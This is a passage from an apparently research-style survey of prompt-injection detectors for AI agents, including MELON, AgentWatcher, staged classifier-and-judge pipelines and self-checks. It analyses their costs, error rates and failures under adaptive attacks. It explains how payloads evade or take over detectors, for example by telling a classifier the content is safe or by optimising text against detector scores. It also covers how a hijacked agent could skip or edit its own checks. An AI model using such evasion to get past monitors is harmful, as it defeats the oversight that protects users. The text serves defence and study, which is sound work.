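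At each step, MELON runs the agent twice. The original run gets the user's request and the full history. The masked run gets only the tool outputs, joined into one text, and a neutral task that shouldn't require any tools. If both runs call the same tool with similar arguments, the call probably came from the tool outputs, and MELON raises an alarm. In the calendar example, the neutral task doesn't involve sending email, so if both runs try to send the private email to the outside address, the instruction probably came from the event description, and MELON detects the attack.

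MELON, by Zhu and colleagues, stores every tool call from the masked runs and compares each new call in the original run with all of them, because the masked run often carries out the attacker's request immediately, while the original run finishes some of the user's work first. It ignores the text that accompanies a call, since the wording can differ even when the calls are identical. It uses embeddings to measure how similar two calls are, much as similarity search does for stored attacks.

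Zhu and colleagues decided against raising an alarm whenever the masked run called any tool. That detector would be simpler, but many injections succeed only in the masked run, and stopping the agent in those cases would interrupt a task that was going well.

MELON was tested on AgentDojo with four attacks and three models. The best-known result is for GPT-4o, with MELON combined with a separate defence that adds text to the prompt. In that setup, attacks succeeded 0.32% of the time and the agent completed 68.72% of user tasks.

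MELON makes its comparison only after the agent has read the tool output and proposed an action, so it is not really an input classifier. It needs a second call to the agent's model at every step. An attack that only changes the agent's written answer wouldn't trigger it, because there is no tool call to compare. It could also miss a payload that changes the amount of a payment the user requested, because the masked run has no reason to make the payment.

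### Adaptive attacks on DataSentinel and MELON

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked both detectors with methods that improve each attempt using the results of earlier ones, and both did much worse. Against DataSentinel, they tried to make an application meant for sentiment analysis do spam detection instead, and the reverse. Their attacks got past the detector every time, and the application's model reached over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, about the same as without a defence. The weakness is therefore wider than DataSentinel's developers thought, since they had found it only when the two tasks were of the same type.

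Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking program had no information about how MELON worked, and 95% when it had full knowledge. Human attackers found another 69 successful injections. These results aren't directly comparable with the 0.32%, which comes from a different model and includes the extra defence, but those differences don't comfortably explain such a large gap.

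DataSentinel and MELON both check a text by giving a model a different instruction from the agent's. An attacker therefore needs text that affects the model under the agent's instruction but not under the detector's. The attack on DataSentinel redefined the user's task instead of ordering a new one, which seems not to interfere with the detector's instruction to repeat a string. The attack on MELON applied only when the model was doing a real task, not when it was summarising.

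Keeping the string or the neutral task secret doesn't help much. An attacker can evade DataSentinel without knowing the string, as long as the injected text leaves the model free to repeat it. MELON could use a different neutral task each time, but the attacker with no knowledge of MELON still found text that worked only in the original run, so hiding the neutral task can't be enough.

### The cost of a staged pipeline

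A developer can run a judge on every tool output, but most outputs are easy enough to classify without one. A common hybrid runs rules first and blocks whatever they match. A small classifier then scores the remaining texts. The pipeline passes those below a low threshold, blocks those above a high one, and sends those in between to a judge.

Let $c_R$, $c_C$ and $c_J$ be the costs of the rules, the classifier and the judge for one text. If a share $q$ of texts gets past the rules, and a share $u$ of those is uncertain, the expected cost per text is

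$$E[C] = c_R + q\,c_C + q\,u\,c_J.$$

Cost here can mean money, computation or time. For time, suppose the rules take 0.001 seconds and the classifier 0.02, which is the figure Wu and Maslowski give for Qualifire's Sentinel. For the judge, Liu and colleagues measured about 1.6 seconds per query with Mistral-7B on an older GPU. If nearly all texts get past the rules and 5% are uncertain, the average is

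$$0.001 + 0.02 + 0.05 \times 1.6 \approx 0.10 \text{ seconds},$$

or about a sixteenth of the time it takes to send everything to the judge. If 20% were uncertain, it would be 0.34 seconds. These timings come from different hardware, so they only give a rough idea. The average also hides the fact that one text in twenty waits more than a second and a half.

### Combining the verdicts

Besides saving time, combining detectors can cover gaps in each one. On BIPIA, Sheltron missed most active code attacks, and the Qwen judge missed nearly all attacks that change how the model answers. Each did reasonably well on the type of attack the other mostly missed, so together they would cover both types fairly well.

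How well a combination works depends on the rule for combining the verdicts. Suppose detector $i$ has a true-positive rate $t_i$ and a false-positive rate $f_i$. If the pipeline flags a text when any detector flags it, an injection gets through only if every detector misses it. If the detectors' errors are independent, the rates are

$$\text{TPR}_{\text{any}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - t_i), \qquad \text{FPR}_{\text{any}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - f_i).$$

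If the pipeline flags a text only when all the detectors do, they are

$$\text{TPR}_{\text{all}} = \prod_i t_i, \qquad \text{FPR}_{\text{all}} = \prod_i f_i.$$

Independence here means that a detector is no more or less likely to miss an injected text when another detector has missed it, and no more or less likely to flag a benign text when another has flagged it. The table applies the formulas to the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and the Qwen judge, using Liu's AgentDojo results at 1% FPR. The ranges in brackets give the possible values if the errors aren't independent.

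| Combination | TPR | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 69.4% | 1% |
| Qwen judge alone | 57.4% | 1% |
| Flag if either flags | 87.0% (69.4% to 100%) | 1.99% (1% to 2%) |
| Flag only if both flag | 39.8% (26.8% to 57.4%) | 0.01% (0% to 1%) |

Flagging an output when either detector flags it catches many more attacks but nearly doubles the false alarms. In a task with 20 benign outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 18% to 33%, again assuming independence. A fair comparison would tighten both thresholds until the combined FPR was 1%, and each detector would then catch fewer attacks.

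One noisy detector can make this kind of pipeline flag far more harmless texts. Adding one with the error rates of Munirathinam's regular expressions on AgentDojo texts would raise the TPR from 87.0% to 93.3% and the FPR from 2.0% to 13.1%. Rules that can block a text by themselves therefore need to be very precise.

The calculated FPR is very low when both detectors must agree, but this result also depends most on the independence assumption. If both detectors raise false alarms on exactly the same texts, the FPR is 1%, a hundred times the calculated value. Some overlap is likely, since a newsletter that quotes attacks could easily fool both. Attackers can also make misses overlap by looking for text that gets past every detector, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

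The staged pipeline mixes the two rules. Suppose the rules flag a share $t_R$ of injections, the classifier blocks a share $t_H$ of the rest outright and sends a share $t_M$ to the judge, and the judge flags a share $t_J$ of those. Then

$$\text{TPR} = 1 - (1 - t_R)(1 - t_H - t_M t_J),$$

and the FPR has the same form, with $f$ in place of $t$. This doesn't require the errors to be independent as long as the developer measures each rate on the texts that actually reach that stage.

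As a made-up example, let the rates for injections be $t_R = 30\%$, $t_H = 50\%$, $t_M = 30\%$ and $t_J = 60\%$, and those for benign texts $f_R = 0.1\%$, $f_H = 0.2\%$, $f_M = 5\%$ and $f_J = 5\%$. The pipeline then catches 77.6% of injections and flags 0.55% of benign texts. Without the judge, the developer would have to either pass all the uncertain texts, which would catch 65% of injections and flag 0.30% of benign texts, or block them all, which would catch 86% and flag 5.3%.

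The judge can't catch injections that the classifier confidently passes, which in the example are 20% of those that get past the rules. If the classifier gives polite requests low scores, it would pass the calendar event without sending it to the judge, even if the judge would have caught it. The judge may also detect a smaller share of injections than usual, because it receives only the texts that the classifier couldn't score confidently.

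### AgentWatcher

AgentWatcher saves work differently, by giving the judge only a small part of the text. When the agent proposes an action, AgentWatcher finds the passages that seem to have caused it and has a language model check them against written rules.

To find the passages, Wang and colleagues run the user's task, the tool outputs and the proposed action through Llama 3.1 8B and read its attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. Let $a_i$ be the average attention that the words of the action pay to token $i$ of the tool outputs. AgentWatcher scores every run of $w$ tokens by

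$$S(i) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} a_{i+k},$$

with $w = 10$. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, so AgentWatcher keeps 150 tokens before and 50 after each high-scoring run to avoid cutting an instruction in half. It selects three such passages, a total of 630 tokens at most.

A smaller model, Qwen3 4B, then reads the passages along with the user's task and the proposed action. Its ten basic rules cover text such as fake system messages, requests for secrets and requests for extra work. Further rules for agents list exceptions, such as instructions the agent needs to follow to finish the task and anything from a source the user named. The model writes a short explanation, gives its verdict and copies out the injected instruction if it finds one. Wang and colleagues trained it on 20,000 examples, rewarding it for copying the right text as well as for giving the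 right verdict.

The exception for named sources would prevent many false alarms on ordinary email. But if a user asks the agent to read Alice's message, whoever controls Alice's account can write instructions that the model is supposed to accept under the rules.

On 200 AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, two kinds of attack each succeeded 22% of the time without a defence, and 1% and 0% of the time with AgentWatcher. With no attack, the agent completed 71% of tasks with the defence and 73% without it. Much of this protection seems to come from the written rules. When the model checked the whole text instead of selected passages, attack success on AgentDojo was the same and the agent completed 70% of tasks. Without the special training, the attacks succeeded 2% and 0% of the time. Selecting passages helped more on some long documents. In a code-completion test, for instance, it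 reduced one attack's success rate from 10% to 3%.

Wang and colleagues measured something different from Liu, so their much better results are not directly comparable. Liu counted the injected texts that a judge failed to flag, whether or not they would have worked on an agent. Wang and colleagues counted only attacks that worked, and their model's input also includes what the agent is about to do.

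AgentWatcher takes 8.2 seconds per check on a modern GPU. Wang and colleagues suggest running it only before risky actions, such as running shell commands or accessing passwords, so that a fixed list of actions serves as a fast first stage. If one action in ten were on the list, the average delay would be about 0.8 seconds per action. But a payload that only affects the agent's answer would never trigger the check.

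The system still has trouble with legitimate requests. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more realistic instructions, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 48.3% of tasks. In one case, the user wanted to buy a pencil set, and the inbox contained a harmless email from Alice asking for a light bulb and providing her account details. The model classified the email as an injection, which followed the rules because the request was outside the user's task and involved money. A human reviewer with only that information might have agreed.

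Wang and colleagues also tried to trick the model that applies the rules, for example by adding a false definition of prompt injection around the payload. On the code-completion dataset, these attacks succeeded 3% to 9% of the time, compared with 21% to 28% without the defence. Two automated methods that optimised text against both models succeeded 6% and 8% of the time, down from 55% and 60%. Wang and colleagues credit the markers that show the model where the untrusted text begins and ends. The results are encouraging, but MELON and DataSentinel also did well in their developers' own tests, and this test didn't involve an agent with tools.

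### Comparing the designs

The table compares the main designs. Its measurements come from different tests and hardware, and the staged pipeline's figures come from the worked examples above. Takeover means that the detector follows the payload's instructions, so a design that cannot be taken over can still miss an attack.

| Design | Computation per text | Latency | False alarms | Exposure to takeover |
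| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | Text matching only | Under 0.001 s | From 0 of 56 to 11 of 97 benign texts for one tool | None |
| Fine-tuned encoder | One pass through a model of about 70 to 600 million parameters | About 0.02 to 0.05 s | 0% to 78.5% of AgentDojo outputs at default thresholds | None, because it only produces a score |
| Prompted judge | One pass through a model of several billion parameters, or more if it writes out its reasoning | About 1.6 s, or several seconds with reasoning | 4.4% to 5.4% of τ-bench outputs for Liu's judges; 89% to 100% of clean texts for Mistral-7B | Yes, for every text |
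| Rules, then encoder, then judge | Mostly the encoder, plus the judge for about 5% of texts | 0.10 s on average, over 1.6 s for uncertain texts | 0.55% | Yes, but only for uncertain texts |
| AgentWatcher | One pass through an 8-billion-parameter model, plus written reasoning from a 4-billion-parameter model | 8.2 s per checked action | Tasks completed fell from 73% to 71% on AgentDojo | Yes, for every checked action |

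## Why a detector that shares the agent's context fails with it

A developer can use the agent itself as the detector by instructing it to decide, before acting on a tool output, whether the output contains an injection. This requires no second model, and the agent already has the user's request in its context. But any injected payload is also in that context when the agent makes the decision.

### The argument and its premises

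The argument against this kind of self-check has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's output depends on everything in its context window.
2. A payload that works changes which instructions the model follows.
3. A check made in that context window comes from the same model reading the same payload.
4. Therefore, the check fails in the cases where it matters.

In the calendar example, if the agent mistakes the sentence in the event description for a request from the user, it will see nothing wrong with sending the email to the outside address. If it first has to say whether the event contains an injection, it will probably say no, for the same reason. The check then catches only injections that the agent would have resisted anyway.

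Once a payload is in the context window, the model reads it again before every later output, including its answer to a self-check. The payload's influence on those outputs can be very small, however. Dhouib and colleagues trained a Gemma model to give the same next-token probabilities whether or not a tool output contained an injection. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the share of tasks the agent completed under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%. The attacks were not adapted to the trained model, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Training like this makes working payloads rarer, but this section's argument concerns the payloads that still work.

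The second premise treats "working" as a property of the payload, when the same payload can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much of the outcome is settled when the agent reads an injection. (Haoxuan Jia is not the Jia who wrote the formal definition of an attack.) They replayed AgentDojo sessions up to that step and then ran the rest many times. Let $Y$ be 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $p_S$ be the probability of success from a particular state $S$, meaning everything in the session up to that point. The share of the variance settled at reading time is

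$$R = \frac{\text{Var}(p_S)}{\text{Var}(Y)}.$$

$R$ would be 1 if half the states always led to a hijack and the other half never did, and 0 if every state led to a hijack half the time. For a Qwen3 agent that acted without writing out any reasoning, $R$ was 0.91. With reasoning turned on, $R$ fell to 0.62, and the decision formed gradually as the model reasoned. A separate self-check run from the same state could therefore give the right answer even though the agent goes on to obey the payload. Reasoning isn't a dependable defence, though, because it reduced attack success for Qwen3 but increased it for two other models.

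The third premise is true by definition, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow from it. In the self-check, the model answers a different question from the one the agent answers when it acts. A payload containing only a request for an email gives no instruction about how to label the calendar event. For the check to fail too, whatever caused the hijack must also affect the label. This happens when the model mistakes the attacker's text for the user's, because the same mistake then leads to both the action and the label. Ye and colleagues found this mistake to be common. The check can also fail when the attacker expects it and includes text aimed at it.

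### When the model notices the injection

Models often detect injections and tell the user about them, which is an obvious objection to the claim that a detector sharing the agent's context fails with it. There is also good evidence that a model's activations can reveal an injection even when the model follows it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu et al., 2026) reports results for linear probes trained on eight open models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes use a model's activations just before it begins its reply to predict whether the latest tool output contains an attack. On tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from the probes' training data, the AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. When a language model rewrote payloads until they succeeded against two of the agents, the probes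 still scored 0.999 and 0.992.

The researchers also tried something close to a self-check, placing a two-option question at the start of the model's reasoning that asked whether a statement about the situation was true, then reading the probabilities of the two answers. For seven of the eight models, the most informative statement about injections had an AUROC between 0.837 and 0.947. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the statements from 96 candidates after seeing the results. The attacks also weren't written to influence the answers. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model under attack can't provide useful information about the attack.

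The objection is weaker as a defence of self-checks, because the injections a model identifies tend to be the ones that fail anyway. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which a probe had detected an injection. When the model's written reasoning included an effective defence, the attack failed 92.9% of the time. When it didn't, there were two main patterns. Either the risk never came up in the reasoning, or the reasoning identified it and the model acted on the payload anyway.

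A self-check could help with the second pattern, because an ordinary program can stop the agent when the model reports an injection, even if the model would otherwise have followed it. But the check still fails if the model mistakes the request for a legitimate one, or if the payload causes it to give the wrong answer.

The probes also show that a detector that shares the agent's context window doesn't always fail with it. They depend on the same payload as the agent, but a separate linear function produces the score, so the agent's model doesn't write the verdict. Even when Dong and colleagues added a sentence telling the model not to represent its awareness of the injection internally, the AUROC was 1.000 for one model and 0.956 for the other. The conclusion should therefore be only that a check tends to fail with the agent when the agent's own output is the verdict, and that an attacker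 who knows about the check can make failure more likely.

### How often both fail

Suppose that 20% of payloads would hijack the agent and that a separate detector misses 10% of payloads. An attack gets through when both things happen. With $H$ for a hijack and $M$ for a miss,

$$P(H \text{ and } M) = P(H) \times P(M \mid H).$$

Suppose 20% of payloads hijack the agent and a detector misses 10% of all payloads. If the two failures are independent, $0.2 \times 0.1 = 2\%$ of payloads get past both. If they aren't, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, since the detector misses only 10%. A self-check that fails whenever the agent is vulnerable catches none of the hijacking payloads, so all 20% succeed.

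| Check | Share of hijacking payloads it misses | Payloads that beat both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate detector, independent errors | 10% | 2% |
| Separate detector, every miss is a hijacking payload | 50% | 10% |
| Self-check that reports three hijacks in ten | 70% | 14% |
| Self-check that fails with every hijack | 100% | 20% |

The difference between 2% and 20% comes partly from the self-check in the last row missing more payloads, at least 20% of them, and not only from its lack of independence. If it caught all the others, a developer who tested it on the whole set would report a respectable detection rate of 80%, even though the check had stopped none of the attacks that would have worked. A better test is to run the agent without the check, keep the payloads that hijack it, and measure the check's miss rate on those.

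In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) ran 210 injections from BIPIA through three detectors separate from the agent, and also gave them to two 2024 Qwen2.5 models with no other defence. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed 41% of the injections, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 detector missed 55.7%. If these failures were independent, 23% of the injections would get past both the detector and the model, and the measured figure was 25%. For Protect AI v2, which missed 68.1%, the predicted figure was 28% and the measured figure was 26%.

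On these attacks, the detectors were about as likely to miss an injection that worked as one that didn't. That is better than a self-check that fails when the agent does, but both detectors missed so many attacks that the advantage was small. The attacks also came from a fixed benchmark. The detectors' failures may not stay nearly independent of the agent's if an attacker searches for text that defeats both the agent and the detector, as Nasr and colleagues did with several detectors.

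### Four arrangements

Developers can separate a checker from the agent to different degrees. In the table, "instruct" means getting a checker to follow the payload, and "evade" means getting a wrong answer from a checker that is working normally.

| Arrangement | Reads the payload | Reads the agent's conversation | Payload can instruct it | Payload can evade it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent checks itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
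| A separate call to the same model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A separate classifier that outputs only a label | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A gate that never reads the payload | No | No | No | Only by choosing an action that the gate allows |

In the second arrangement, the program starts a fresh conversation with the model and includes only what the judge needs, as Liu did with his judges. AgentWatcher, by Wang and colleagues, has a default prompt that instructs the monitor to analyse the untrusted text and not to answer the user's question.

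Running the detector in a fresh conversation removes some routes of attack. Suppose a calendar event falsely says that the company has already approved any request from a certain sender, and a later email from that sender makes a request. An agent checking itself reads the email with the false approval still in its context window, but a separate judge reads the email alone. The judge also doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so it can't be influenced by any argument the agent has produced for believing that the request is genuine.

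Developers can isolate the judge from the agent's context, but like any input classifier, it still has to process the payload to label it. If the email contains text that would mislead the model in any conversation, using a new conversation won't help.

A fixed-label classifier, such as Prompt Guard 2, also reads the payload, but it isn't trained to carry out instructions, so an attacker can only look for wording that gets a low score.

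A gate that never reads the payload must judge something else, usually the proposed action. In the calendar example, a rule could allow email only to the colleague the user named, which would block a message to the outside address whatever the event description contained. Dhouib and colleagues describe a more elaborate design, CaMeL, which derives the order of operations from the user's request and enforces its policies outside the model. In a doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) proposes a gate that checks each tool call against a list of what the session may do and verifies a cryptographic signature, which takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

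Some gates use a language model but withhold the untrusted text from it. The auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code and the critic in Google's Chrome browser work roughly this way. None of these gates is an input classifier, and they can't stop an attack that stays within the rules, such as a payload that puts a false meeting time in the summary for the colleague.

### Takeover and evasion

A payload can get past a detector by taking it over with an instruction, such as to answer "safe", or by evading it. The method affects which detectors are at risk and how an attacker prepares payloads. A sentence that takes over a detector might work with many payloads, whereas evasion often requires rewriting each one.

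To test the difference, Biswas added a short passage to each of the roughly 210 malicious texts, telling the classifier that the content was safe and how to answer. He then compared the detectors' results with and without the passage.

| Detector | Attacks missed without the addition | Attacks missed with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted as a judge | 70.8% | 80.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 55.7% | 4.3% |
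| Protect AI v2 | 68.1% | 18.6% |

The judge missed 31 attacks that it had caught before and caught 10 that it had missed. The two fixed-label classifiers still caught every attack they had caught before, and together they made 212 additional correct detections, probably because the added passage looks like the attacks in their training data. An attempt to take over one detector can therefore make the attack easier for another to detect, which is a good reason to run a fixed-label classifier before a judge.

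Biswas never let the judge write a reply and calculated its score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", but this didn't protect it. The passage could still change those probabilities because they come from a model trained to follow instructions. Prompt Guard 2 is hard to instruct because of how Meta trained it, not merely because it outputs a label. Restricting a judge to a label is still worthwhile because it limits what the judge can do after a takeover, but it doesn't prevent the takeover.

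The test used only one fixed passage and one small judge from 2024, so the ten-point increase is weak evidence about current models or attackers who try repeatedly. There is more research on attacks against judges that grade or compare answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies on the security of language-model judges, including attacks from 2024 that made judges pick the attacker's chosen response.

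*Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025) compared several such attacks on two judges with 3 billion parameters each. Both models date from 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest. A plain written instruction to prefer one answer changed about 5% of verdicts, compared with just over 1% for random text of the same length. Text that an optimisation program had tuned to change the verdict succeeded 31% and 32% of the time. Shuffling the tokens of successful attacks reduced their success rate to about 3%, so the order of the tokens was essential.

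It isn't clear whether optimised text like this takes over a judge or evades it. Maloyan's thesis similarly distinguishes instructive attacks, which give the judge a command, from content attacks, which shift its verdict by changing what it evaluates. His attack program, which combines small token changes with paraphrasing, succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma 3 4B, a small model from 2025, without access to the model's internals. With a majority vote of seven different models, success fell to 19.3%. Proprietary models were harder to attack than open ones.

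*Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025), published by the security firm HiddenLayer, reports that the same untrusted text could mislead both the underlying model and the judges in OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit at their default settings.

### Willison's objection

Within days of naming prompt injection, Simon Willison argued in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022) that using one language model to protect another is fundamentally flawed. He quoted an attack by Marco Bueno that addressed the main model first and then the injection detector. He also predicted that filters would block harmless articles about prompt injection.

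He argued more broadly that a security measure that works 99% of the time isn't good enough, because attackers will search for the remaining 1%. At a joint-failure rate of 2%, where each payload independently has a 2% chance of beating both the agent and the detector, an attacker who tries 20 payloads has a $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%, chance of at least one success. At 10%, the chance is 88%, and at 20% it is 99%. Real attackers also learn from failures, so their chances should improve with each attempt.

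Bueno's trick works against judges, but Biswas's results suggest that it would backfire against fixed-label classifiers. Willison's point about the remaining 1% applies to both kinds of detector. Adding another detector to protect the judge doesn't guarantee that every attack will be caught, because an attacker may be able to fool that detector too. One of the filters that Li and colleagues used to protect a judge, for example, was itself a language model.

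Willison still wanted separate inputs for instructions and data, and he noted in 2024 that system prompts hadn't reliably provided this. He accepted that 95% protection might be enough for some applications, and that a person could approve the most dangerous actions. This seems a fair way to use detectors. Reducing successful attacks from 20% to 2% is useful when a mistake does little harm or can be reversed, but it doesn't justify giving an agent unsupervised access to a bank account.

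### Nine configurations under attack

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared defences inside the model's context with defences outside it. A chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro had three secrets in its system prompt. An attacking program based on the same model tried to extract them with ten prompts per round, and used the chatbot's replies to improve the most successful prompts. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations.

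Each leak received a score from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret and the rest for fragments of the system prompt. The table shows how long five separate defences lasted before a leak scored at least 0.9, and how the output filter compared.

| Defence | Where it operates | First severe leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern rules, then Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | Before the chatbot reads the prompt | Round 39 |
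| Rules against revealing secrets | In the chatbot's context | Round 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | In the chatbot's context | Round 84 |
| A ranking that puts the system prompt above the user | In the chatbot's context | Round 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | In the chatbot's context | Round 277 |
| A filter for text from the system prompt | After the chatbot replies | None in 500 rounds |

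The four defences inside the context relied on the chatbot to protect itself while it read the attacker's text, and all four failed, consistent with the argument. But the separate input filter failed first. It had its own instructions and ran in a separate model call, but it still had to recognise each attack, and the attacking program kept finding new ways to phrase its requests. Deep and colleagues attribute the failure to this variety of phrasing, which would make it evasion rather than takeover. The difference between rounds 39 and 49 could easily be chance, but there is no sign that separation alone made the filter last longer.

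The output filter only checks whether the reply contains text from the system prompt and never reads the payload, so persuading the chatbot doesn't help the attacker. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on configurations with this filter, but they describe the test as six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.

The perfect score is partly a result of how Deep and colleagues measured leaks. The filter and the scoring program both search for exact text, so a secret that the chatbot spelled out letter by letter or encoded in Base64 would get past the filter and not be counted as a leak. They acknowledge this. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's services.

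The experiment also differs from an attack on an agent that reads web pages. The attacker typed directly to the chatbot and read every reply, which gives much better feedback than an attacker using a malicious page or email would usually get. An agent's harmful actions are harder to list in advance than three secret strings. The results support using ordinary code to check for exact, known conditions, but they don't show that an output filter would protect an agent in general.

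Combining weaker defences helped. With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, and the worst scored only 0.1. The input filter may therefore have been useful in combination, even though it was the first to fail by itself.

### Keeping the detector separate in practice

A separate model call doesn't guarantee much if the rest of the program lets the payload bypass it. The scan has to finish before the text enters the agent's context window. Otherwise, the program must later remove both the text and anything the agent wrote under its influence.

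Some evidence suggests that early detection is also more accurate. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) compared probes that read an agent's internal activations at two points. With Qwen3-14B and a 5% false positive rate, a probe run on the tool's text caught 97% of attacks, while one run later, as the agent called a function, caught only 53%. This supports checking early, but both probes read the agent's own activations, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of a scan outside the agent.

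Wu and Maslowski suggest that their detector could run in parallel with the main application to save time, provided the application doesn't alter anything, such as a database. An agent needs a stricter condition, because even opening a web page can leak data if the agent puts private information in the address. A developer could let the agent's model start working during the scan, but the program should hold back every tool call and reply until the scan finishes, and discard the work if the detector flags the text.

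The detector should also return a label to the program, not free text to the agent. An explanation might quote or paraphrase the payload, and if the program adds that explanation to the agent's context window, the attack reaches the agent through the detector. Attackers can also target the explanation. Maloyan and colleagues optimised text both to change a judge's verdict and to fill its justification with praise for the wrong answer. The verdict changed 15% to 17% of the time.

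A program can accept only two answers from a judge, "safe" and "injected", and treat anything else as a flag. If a judge writes out its reasoning to improve its accuracy, the program can log the reasoning for human reviewers and pass on only the label. AgentWatcher's monitor copies out the injected instruction, which is useful in a log but shouldn't go back to the agent. Reviewers should be careful with such logs too, especially if they use another language model to summarise them. Scores are also best kept private, because an attacker can use small changes in a score to improve a payload.

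The agent must have no control over the detector. If the detector is a tool that the agent can choose to call, a hijacked agent can skip it or send it a harmless version of the text. The surrounding program should run it automatically on the original text from every untrusted source. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the detector's prompt or threshold, approve an exception, or keep resubmitting text until it passes. Coding agents need particular care because they may have permission to edit the files that configure their own checks.

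### Removing, warning or stopping

After the detector flags a text, the program can remove it, warn the agent or stop the task. If the program removes the entire tool output, the agent can continue with its remaining information, but the result may be wrong in a way the user doesn't notice, such as a summary that omits Thursday's most important meeting. The program should therefore tell the user that something is missing, in fixed wording that doesn't quote the flagged text.

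Removing just the suspicious passage works only if the detector finds the whole payload. Removal also lets attackers hide content from the agent. Someone who wants an agent to overlook a page of complaints could add a phrase that detectors are known to flag, and the program would then remove the complaints.

A warning leaves the text in place and tells the agent not to follow instructions in it. False alarms do less harm, since the agent can still use the information, but the defence again depends on a model that has read the payload. Dong and colleagues tested a strong form of warning. When their probe detected an injection, the program inserted a short passage about resisting injections at the start of the agent's own reasoning, and again on each of the next three turns. They compared this with inserting the passage at every turn, and with adding a reminder to every tool output. The table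 shows the results on a difficult set of AgentDojo attacks for two of the six models. The task completion figures come from separate runs without attacks.

| Defence | Qwen3-8B: attacks that succeeded | Qwen3-8B: tasks completed | Qwen3.5-27B: attacks that succeeded | Qwen3.5-27B: tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.2% | 65.6% | 34.6% | 92.4% |
| Reminder on every tool output | 18.2% | 68.0% | 0.1% | 89.0% |
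| Passage in the reasoning at every turn | 3.6% | 54.3% | 0.0% | 82.4% |
| Passage only after the probe detects an injection | 2.9% | 69.1% | 0.0% | 89.7% |

Using the probe to decide when to warn the agent kept nearly all the protection and avoided most of the lost work. But for Qwen3.5-27B, a simple reminder on every output was almost as good and needed no detector. These results are for prepared attacks. The adaptive attacks in the same paper tested whether the probe could still detect the injection, not whether a warned agent would resist a payload written to explain the warning away.

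The joint-failure calculation can include the choice between removal and warning. Let $h$ be the share of payloads that hijack an unwarned agent, $w$ the share that hijack a warned one, and $t$ the detector's true-positive rate. If the detector's errors are independent of the agent's, the attack success rates are

$$\text{removal: } (1-t)h, \qquad \text{warning: } (1-t)h + tw.$$

With $h = 20\%$, $t = 90\%$ and an assumed $w = 2\%$, 2% of attacks succeed under removal and 3.8% under warning. The higher rate could be acceptable for a summarising assistant whose detector raises many false alarms.

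Stopping the task lets the user decide what to do, but it is the most disruptive response to a false alarm. It can also make a defence look better than it is. Dhouib and colleagues point out that ending work early gives attackers fewer opportunities, so an agent can have a low attack success rate even though it fails at its job. Stopping makes most sense just before a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider, where the user would probably rather answer a question than undo the result.

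## Why separation does not make failures independent

A detector outside the agent's context window still reads text the attacker wrote, so the attacker can look for one payload that gets past both the detector and the agent. The earlier estimate that 2% of payloads would get past both assumed the two fail independently, but an attacker can test many versions and send only the one that works.

### One text, two conditions

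Let $D(x)$ be the detector's score for a text $x$, $T$ its threshold, and $A(x)$ the probability that the agent does what the attacker wants after reading $x$. The attacker needs a text for which

$$D(x) < T \quad \text{and} \quad A(x) \geq a,$$

where $a$ is whatever success rate the attacker will settle for. A detection rate gives the share of some collection of attacks that fails the first condition. It doesn't reveal whether any text meets both, or how long it takes to find one. If 2 in 100 rewordings meet both conditions, an attacker will need to test about 50 on average. After that, the attacker can send the same text to everyone who uses that agent and detector, and the 2% no longer describes their risk.

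An injection must both get past the classifier and persuade the agent, and these two conditions partly conflict. Blunt commands are the easiest attacks to detect, but softening one to lower its score may also make the agent less likely to follow it. The fewer texts that can meet both conditions, the more protection the classifier adds.

Feedback from the detector makes such texts much easier to find. Suppose a combination lock has three dials with ten digits each. If the lock only opens or stays shut, a thief may need 1,000 tries. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 30 are enough. A detector's score is a similar kind of help, because an attacker who lowers it from 0.97 to 0.80 knows the change was an improvement even though the detector still flags the text. Without any feedback from the detector, the attacker sees only that the agent did nothing, and can't tell whether the detector removed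 the text or the agent ignored it. (Payloads are less convenient than dials, since a change that lowers the score can spoil the effect on the agent.)

The attacker may not need to contact the target to get this feedback. The detectors in Liu's comparison are publicly available to download, so anyone can run them privately and score thousands of versions.

### An attacker who adapts

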